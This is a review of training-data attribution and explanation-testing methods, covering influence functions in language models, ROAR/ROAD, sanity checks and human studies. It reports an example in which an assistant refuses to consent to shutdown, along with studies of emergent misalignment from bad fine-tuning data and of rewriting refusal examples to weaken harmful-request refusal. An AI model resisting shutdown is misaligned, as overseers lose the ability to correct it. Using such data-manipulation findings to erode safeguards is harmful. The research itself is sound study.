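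Many other methods that follow the training run introduce further error by assuming plain gradient descent. Developers usually train modern models with AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step size using past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and tested it by leaving an example out of a single update and continuing the run. For GPT-2, a small language model, this version raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. MAGIC avoids the mismatch because it differentiates through the optimizer used in training.

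Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of updates after the omitted example, which is consistent with Schioppa and colleagues' theory. For the language model Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method's correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but 0.28 at the highest. Deng and colleagues found that differences caused by hardware and rounding were small by comparison.

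### Why groups are harder than single examples

Someone cleaning up a dataset usually removes many records at once. The standard way to estimate the effect of removing them is to add up the estimates for each record, but the true effect can be quite different.

The fully trained model predicts 5, the mean of 2, 4 and 9. Removing the 2 raises the prediction to 6.5, and removing the 4 raises it to 5.5. These changes add up to 2, but removing both values raises the prediction by 4, to 9, because neither low value is left to pull it down. The influence estimates for the two removals add up to only 1.33, because they again ignore the drop in curvature.

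For a mean, the true effect of removing m out of n values is n/(n − m) times the sum of the influence estimates. The sum is therefore almost exact when 1% of the data is removed, but only half the true effect when half is removed. The error is less predictable for neural networks. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew as they removed more examples. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the CIFAR-10 data instead of 1%, the exact method's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.78. On the children's stories, it stayed above 0.99.

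Large individual effects within a group can also cancel when they are summed. In the original loan records, 50 borrowers with steady income and high debt repaid and 50 did not. Removing ten of each leaves the refused applicant's score at 0.5, as does removing 20 borrowers with neither feature. The estimated group effect is zero in both cases, but only the first group contains large individual effects. If the lender later found that only the ten repayments in that group were wrongly recorded and removed just those records, the score would fall to 0.44.

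*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measures this hidden variation and uses it to improve the estimate. The method sorts a group's members into clusters with similar estimated effects on the parameters. It then adjusts each cluster's contribution, taking into account the curvature lost with the removed examples. In the example of the mean, including that curvature raises the estimate from 1.33 to the correct value of 4. For logistic regression and two neural networks, the adjusted estimates were more accurate than simple sums. But Choi and colleagues measured accuracy against the PBRF, so the improvement may not carry over to models retrained from scratch.

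## What has influence tracing found in language models?

Retraining a large language model to check an influence estimate takes too much compute, so the early studies ranked training documents by estimated influence and judged the rankings by reading the documents. Later studies trained smaller models from scratch, or repeated only a short final stage of training, to test whether the top-ranked documents matter as much as estimated.

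### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues published the first large study in 2023, covering four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They measured how 512-token passages from the pretraining data influenced the log-probability of a given response to a given prompt. Pretraining data is the huge collection of general text that a model learns from before developers turn it into an assistant. For most of their results, they scanned at least 10 million passages, without first selecting those that shared words with the response. This was still only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some more influential passages.

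In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words like "continue" and "existing" with this reply but little else. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The same shift from shared words to shared themes appeared in programming, mathematics and text in other languages.

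Influence was also spread over many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. Grosse and colleagues plotted eight responses, and none had a passage with an influence as high as 1, which would multiply the probability of the response by about 2.7. These results suggest the models were not reproducing a few memorised texts.

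Word order had an unexpectedly large effect on influence. A training passage had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response, and reversing the order reduced its influence to nearly zero. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a passage would have to mention the office before George Washington's name. This fits how language models are trained, since a text that puts the name first trains the model only to predict the office from the name.

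These lists look plausible, but Grosse and colleagues did not check their estimates against full retraining. They also usually left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because such passages often looked irrelevant. It is unclear whether those passages were errors or real influences, but omitting them makes the published examples look more sensible than the raw rankings. The study covered only pretraining, and its models were smaller than the assistant that wrote many of the responses. It can therefore show where a model might have picked up such a reply, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

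### Answers and methods

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the same technique to investigate whether models look up the answers to reasoning problems or work them out. For two models built by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

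The 500 most influential documents included one with the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers did find documents containing the result of an intermediate step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these ranked outside the top 500.

The influential documents for mathematical questions often contained a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, the 100 most influential documents included one with the formula or code for it in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas most factual questions had different influential documents. This pattern was mostly absent for questions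 that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, so similar wording does not explain it. Ruis and colleagues do think the format of the written steps explains some of it.

The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the models might instead rely on rare documents that contain the worked answers and that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for problems as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers. They also tested their scores on fine-tuning data, where retraining is feasible. Removing the documents ranked most influential lowered a model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This supports the method, but nobody has run the same test on the pretraining data used for the main result.

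### Where text search does better

Searching the training data for a fact's words is another way to find its source, and it takes much less computation than influence tracing. BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s, does this without using the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared BM25 with TrackStar, their own influence method, which compares compressed gradients after scaling them all to the same length. Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages tend to rank highest because their gradients are large. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and searched all of the passages for the sources of 5,415 facts.

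They measured how often the top ten passages included one that stated the fact, and how much the probability of the correct answer rose when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage.

| Method | Facts with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had over 2.5 times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, the sentences TrackStar chose had more effect than sentences known to state the fact. However, the measure of effect favours TrackStar because it relies on an extra training step that follows the gradient at the end of training, and TrackStar uses the same gradient. It shows how a passage would change the model now, which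 may differ from how the passage changed it during the original training.

This difference is one reason influential passages can differ from passages that state the fact. A passage stating a fact that the model now predicts well has a small gradient and gets a low score, even if the model originally learned the fact from that passage.

Passages can also support an answer without stating it. The model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages make a common answer, such as "English", more likely. Some are noise, like the podcast announcement that ranked first when the model was asked where Cadillac was founded.

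The loan model without its interaction term shows the same effect. For the refused applicant with steady income and high debt, a search for matching records would return only the 100 borrowers with the same income and debt status. Each of them who repaid has an influence of about +0.0032 on the applicant's score. But a borrower with high debt and no steady income who repaid also has an influence of about +0.0022, because that unexpected repayment raises the formula's starting score. A borrower with steady income and low debt who repaid has an influence of only +0.0004, because the formula already predicted repayment.

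Chang and colleagues found that the two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer. For 28.5% of the model's answers that were marked wrong, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, and many of these answers were correct alternatives to the expected one. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor" when the expected answer was "comedian".

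### Removing a property and looking for it

None of these studies knew in advance which documents a model had needed. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported a test in which they controlled this. It had three steps:

1. They removed from the training data every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun that matches its subject.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another on what remained. They then kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the other got wrong, which indicates that the full model had learned them from the removed sentences.
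3. They ranked training sentences by their influence on the full model and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

Each grammar test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, to cancel out what the two had in common. The models were small, had designs based on GPT-2, and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

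The removal worked for most of the grammar. With the most training data, accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. But the larger models still handled sentences like "There are few cars" well, perhaps because the filter had missed some examples.

| Property | Example | Removed sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars. | up to 86% |
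| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore. | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | up to 30% |
| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland. | up to 35% |

K-FAC, the simpler version of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. Comparing gradients with no correction for curvature did worst. The study did not include MAGIC because it is too slow for this many test cases.

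BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly, since searching for "himself" is enough. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the rest. Its poor result on facts doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues, because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the words "France" and "Germany", so BM25 can no longer favor sentences that mention both Paris and France. It did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

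Influence functions worked poorly for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation when there was no incorrect sentence for comparison. Someone tracing an ordinary response usually has no such sentence, so their results would probably be worse than the figures in the table.

Most of the other sentences in the top ten for grammar were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it also links "boy" with a masculine word. Sentences with only a negation, or only a word like "anymore", ranked highly for the combination of the two. For facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives more weight to a single name in a very short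 text.

A sentence from outside the removed set can still be a correct result, because a model can learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences of this indirect kind for 15 points of grammar. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences. The low figures therefore understate how often influence functions find sentences that matter, though nobody has shown this for the facts.

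The results on facts are also the least certain. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. There were only 52 facts in one collection of text, and 261 in the other, that the full model got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong. Each model was trained once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Tracing a concept

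An influence function explains the probability of particular words, but a developer may want to know what made a model cruel or sycophantic in general. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that recommends buying a weapon for revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced this response to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

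Their alternative replaces the output in the formula with the strength of a concept inside the network. Researchers can represent a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer, for example by comparing the activations for cruel and kind responses. The strength of the concept for an input x is then v · a(x), where a(x) is the list of activations. The influence of a training example z becomes

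∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

up to sign and scale. Only the first gradient differs from the usual formula. For the response about revenge, this version pointed to training examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The main test used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the top ones, fine-tuned again and had another language model score the responses for "evil" or sycophancy. Removing the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence functions reduced the bad behavior, and using Concept Influence for the ranking reduced it more on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples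 could make a model more "evil" than training on all of them.

Faster versions drop the Hessian and the gradients. The simplest scores each example by v · a(z), which measures how strongly the concept is present when the model processes that example. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. It worked well when the bad examples resembled the behavior in question, such as harmful opinions and "evil" responses. It sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were wrong answers to school maths problems, which contain nothing obviously evil. The full formula did better there because it estimates how training on an example would change the model, not only what the example contains.

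On a real collection of conversations, the simplest version did best. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that this version ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small, so they are weaker evidence than the tests with planted data.

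### When removal changes nothing

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported similar experiments on ordinary assistant behaviors, with much less success. They fine-tuned a version of the open model OLMo 3 that had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, using 25,000 example conversations. They then tried to remove seven behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

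They ranked the conversations with EK-FAC and three other methods. One used a language model to rate how much each conversation might encourage the behavior. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that detects the behavior in a model's activations. The third compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations for each conversation with how it had shifted them for prompts that bring out the behavior. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of conversations and fine-tuned again. For every behavior except refusal, removing the top-ranked conversations mostly did no better than removing the same number at random.

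Only about 0.2% of the conversations contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model validate feelings less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of responses with bold text. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems still showed most of the behaviors, but its refusal rate did not rise. Adding the conversations that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal made it start refusing.

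To check that the rankings could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned responses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
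| Activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad examples than activation shifts did but left twice as much misalignment, so it must have missed the ones that contributed most to it. This agrees with Kowal and colleagues' finding that tracing a concept works better than tracing particular outputs, though ordinary influence functions did better in their tests. The judge's perfect result is less informative than it looks, because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise by reading and the judge, like BM25, used no information about the model being explained.

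Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures on ordinary behaviors. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviors through slight effects spread over nearly all the data, so that no small set of examples is responsible. Or the model may already have learned how assistants behave from earlier training, so almost any fine-tuning that makes it act like an assistant would bring out all of those habits. They favor the second explanation because the earlier training had included many assistant-style conversations. When they started from a version of the model without that stage of training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of validating feelings.

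The experiments used a scaled-down version of real fine-tuning, with about 1% of the original data, and trained only small add-on matrices while the model's own weights stayed fixed. The resulting model gave usable assistant-style answers in 49% of cases, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3, which made the behaviors harder to measure. The rankings failed to control common habits in this one small model, but some training examples could still have been responsible for those habits.

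### Rewriting the same examples

Removing a training example may have little effect if thousands of others teach the same thing. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues tested whether changing the content of influential examples increases their effect. Using four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they compared deleting these examples, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses.

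Researchers used EK-FAC to study abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. One of the encouraging examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal to give one. The discouraging examples included a confident answer to a question that invited the model to say it didn't know.

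Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to what influence functions predict. Trying other weights did not help. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced the responses with refusals to answer, the models abstained more often. Replacing the responses with direct answers made the models abstain less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

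They found the same contrast when they tested refusal of harmful requests on the largest of the four models. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, the model scored 0.841 after normal fine-tuning. Deleting the examples that most encouraged refusal gave 0.825, which was no worse than the 0.806 from deleting random ones. Rewriting them to comply with harmful requests gave 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On another benchmark, the same rewriting gave 0.334 for influential examples and 0.346 for random ones, so choosing by influence made almost no difference. Rewriting examples to encourage refusal also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

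Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find good places to intervene even when reweighting those examples has little effect. But deletion is more relevant to explaining a prediction, because it tests whether the model would have behaved differently without the original example. Rewriting an example's response gives the model something new to learn, so its success shows only that the example's question was a good place to add it. Most of the selected examples did involve unanswerable questions, so the rankings had found relevant data. A developer could use such a list to decide which responses to rewrite, but could not cite it as the reason the model abstained.

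## How are explanations tested, and how do they do?

Researchers can check an influence estimate by retraining the model and comparing the actual change with the estimate. Feature attributions are harder to check. If an explanation assigns 0.45 to income and 0.25 to low debt, no measurement on the model can confirm those numbers, because they depend on a rule for dividing the features' joint effect. Most tests therefore check something that should follow if the attribution is right. Some examine the model, and others examine what people can do after seeing the explanation.

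### Deleting the top-ranked features

A removal test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. The further it falls, the better the explanation scores. For the approved loan applicant, changing steady income to "no" lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, while changing low debt to "no" lowers it only to 0.5. An explanation that ranks income first therefore scores better than one that ranks debt first. But the test uses only the order of the features. Gradients, LIME and Shapley values gave different numbers for this applicant but all ranked income first, so they would score the same.

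The result also depends on what replaces a deleted feature. For the refused applicant with steady income and high debt, setting "low debt" to "no" changes nothing, because it is already "no". Debt would then appear unimportant in the test, as it does in a Shapley value with the same baseline.

Researchers often test explanations of text models with two scores: comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how well those words alone reproduce it. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, used both on a model that classifies cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The model classified cases as well as before, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations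 worsened in all five training runs. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. An explanation method's score on one model may therefore not apply to another equally accurate model.

The main objection to removal tests is that the model was not trained on photographs with missing pixels, so its output may fall because the image is unfamiliar and not because the missing pixels mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this effect. It used a network that classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced the network's accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived the deletion, and most of the original fall came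 from the unfamiliar images.

### Training again after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues turned this remedy into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
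4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method.

The first test of ROAR used synthetic data with 16 features, only four of them informative. A deliberately wrong ranking put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when useless features were removed, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features were gone and removal of the informative ones began.

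On three large photograph collections, three standard methods did worse than deleting pixels at random: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network). They did no better than a filter that marks the edges in an image without using the network. Averaging over noisy copies of the image with SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants did far better than random deletion: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

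The way the test ranks pixels may explain part of the poor result. A pixel with a large negative attribution strongly affects the output, but sorting from high to low puts it at the bottom of the list. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions before ranking, the three basic methods did slightly better than random deletion.

ROAR also judges an explanation of one model by training a different one. Suppose income and low debt always occur together in the lender's records, and the trained model puts all its weight on income. A correct explanation credits income alone. If ROAR deletes income and retrains, the new model puts the weight on low debt and predicts equally well, so the correct explanation appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem with redundant features and suggested looking for a sharp fall in accuracy once the last of them is removed.

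A less obvious flaw is that the holes carry information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test deletes it, but the retrained network can still classify the image from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score. They also trained a network on only the outlines of the deleted areas. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

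This leak makes the rankings unstable. A good explanation should do well whether the test deletes the most relevant pixels first or the least relevant ones first. When Rong and colleagues replaced the deleted pixels with a fixed colour, the rankings of eight methods under the two orders had a correlation of −0.01. One version of integrated gradients ranked first of four under one order and last under the other.

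Their alternative, ROAD, fills each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the deleted area hard to detect. The correlation between the two orders rose to about 0.6. The filled images also looked normal enough that retraining hardly changed the rankings, so ROAD skips it, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Researchers still use ROAD. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, reports ROAD scores because ordinary deletion tests can leak information through the shape of the holes.

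However, ROAD shares another bias with ROAR. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The scores improved because blurring makes the deleted pixels form connected patches, and deleting patches destroys more of a photograph than deleting scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues deleted half of each bird photograph without using the model, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy if the deleted pixels were scattered at random but only 28% if they formed one randomly chosen rectangle.

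This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to delete whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, scored slightly better than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. In the same experiment, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were gone, which gives critics of integrated gradients some support. But a method may score poorly on ROAR more because the pixels it ranks highest are scattered than because they are the wrong ones. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's maps along with its score.

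### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more modest test. An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. They replaced the trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after.

Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. These latter maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which can look like a sensible explanation because people often expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

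With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained parameters. But the signs of the attributions had changed, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost at once. The outline remains because the method multiplies by the input, whatever the model's parameters are.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them, so the networks learned nothing that holds for new images. An explanation of a medical scan that looks the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses cannot show how scans relate to diagnoses. Gradients and Grad-CAM also changed substantially in this check. Maps from integrated gradients changed sign but kept the shape of the input, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

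Many researchers later used the first check to rank methods, treating the largest change as the best result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to this use on two grounds in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that the ranking favors noise. The usual similarity measure is lowest when two maps are unrelated, so a method that returned random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps explain why they score well.

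The second objection is that a partly randomised network may call for an explanation similar to the original network's. If the lower layers filter out a patch of lake, the later layers cannot use it, whatever their parameters are. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should stay similar too.

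They also ran a removal test that replaced patches of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients, nearly reversing the order from the scrambling check. Several of the researchers helped invent LRP, and they concede that removal tests are also flawed. Their argument does little to defend guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. But it does show that the scrambling check works only as a pass-or-fail test, in which failing makes a method suspect but passing doesn't establish that it is right.

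Binder and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same method passed or failed depending on the task and the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the backward pass unmodified did respond to scrambled parameters.

### Planting the answer

The most direct test uses a model whose workings the researchers already know. Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether LIME could recover the ten words that a simple classifier used. Similarly, an explanation of the loan formula would be wrong if it gave a large score to a third, unused feature. Such tests can show that a method misses a feature or credits one the model doesn't use, but they don't establish how much credit each feature should get.

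To test explanations of neural networks, researchers usually plant a cue in the training data, such as a mark that appears only on images of one class. They must then confirm that the network uses the cue, for instance by adding the mark to other images and checking that the output changes. Otherwise, an explanation that ignores the mark could be correct.

A weaker version of this test compares the explanation with what people consider relevant, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* includes three such scores. They measure plausibility more than faithfulness. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow and gets a low score for missing the wolf. A map that always highlights the centre of the image may score well, because photographers tend to put the object there.

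### Forty-one groups of measures

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that introduced a way of scoring explanations without human subjects. It sorted the measures into 41 groups, arranged by how much they interfere with the model or its data.

| What the measure needs | Example | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| only the explanation and the input | how many features the explanation lists | 13 |
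| the model's outputs or activations | how closely a surrogate matches the model | 13 |
| altered inputs | removal tests | 7 |
| an altered model | scrambling checks, ROAR | 6 |
| specially built data or models | planted answers | 2 |

The two groups in the last row are among the more popular, since 119 publications propose tests against known or annotated answers. Another 75 propose removal tests guided by the explanation.

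Someone judging the refused applicant's explanation can apply the measures in the first three rows to that explanation and the lender's actual model. Scrambling checks, ROAR and planted answers show how a method behaves on other models, which helps in choosing a method but does not establish that this explanation is right.

Dembinsky and colleagues also sorted the measures by the quality they assess, such as brevity, stability, speed or agreement with human expectations. Faithfulness, which they call fidelity, has the most measures, with 18 groups aimed directly at it, but they found no universally accepted way to measure it. Across all qualities, few measures come with a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones, and researchers have not agreed on how to combine several scores. For explanations written in ordinary language, Dembinsky and colleagues found only two groups of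 measures in use, though they consider 15 others adaptable.

Some scores also measure what a method was designed to achieve. For example, a counterfactual search that minimises distance will do well on a test of distance. Dembinsky and colleagues doubt that the score is an independent check in such cases. Where no threshold exists, they suggest comparing an explanation with a random one, as Hooker and colleagues did.

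### Can people predict the model?

An explanation that passes every test on the model may still be useless to its readers. Researchers can check by asking people to predict what the model will do, with and without the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two such tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 sessions and 2,166 predictions. The students predicted the outputs of two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

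In the first test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's answers for the new cases again. In the second test, they saw a case with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an edited version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the original cases, so students could not succeed by working out the true label.

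Before seeing explanations, the students answered correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for census records. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed afterwards. The last two columns group the same predictions by test instead of by kind of data.

| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
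| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Similar stored example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant. The margins of error ranged from 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But about one in twenty such comparisons would reach significance by chance, so both significant results need repeating. The second is also weak evidence for post-hoc methods, because the stored examples came from a separate network that classifies cases by their similarity to those examples.

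In one case where the explanations failed, the model gave a positive rating to a review that began by calling a film "bittersweet". Replacing that word and two others changed the model's answer to negative. The anchor for the original answer was the single word "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied after the edit and gave no information about the new answer. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 and left most of the score in the constant term, which suggested that no small edit would change the answer. After seeing explanations, the students got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this case.

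The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. These ratings did not predict whether the students would get the edited case right, although the data could not rule out a small link. They rated the combined explanations among the best, but those explanations brought no clear benefit. Asking users to rate an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

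Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a more favourable case in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). In their experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its coefficients. This explanation was faithful because the coefficients were the model itself.

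People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model could predict its outputs better, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that advice was good. People who saw a model's coefficients were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers' best explanation is information overload, because the extra numbers seemed to distract people from how unusual an apartment was. An explanation may therefore help people predict a model's outputs while making them worse at catching its errors, or the reverse.

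### Better decisions or more agreement

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. In most of these studies, the system was more accurate than the people, so the improvement does not show that anyone understood the model. If a person is right 70% of the time and a model 90%, the person can improve by accepting every suggestion without reading the explanation.

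Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues removed this advantage in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also from 2021. They chose systems about as accurate as the participants, so that people could gain only by accepting good advice and rejecting bad. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from the American law school admission test. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

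Meta-analyses have found similar results. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. In a 2025 meta-analysis of classification tasks, Felix Haag found that people did better with explained advice than without any help, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation hardly mattered, but the estimated benefit varied with the studies' risk of bias.

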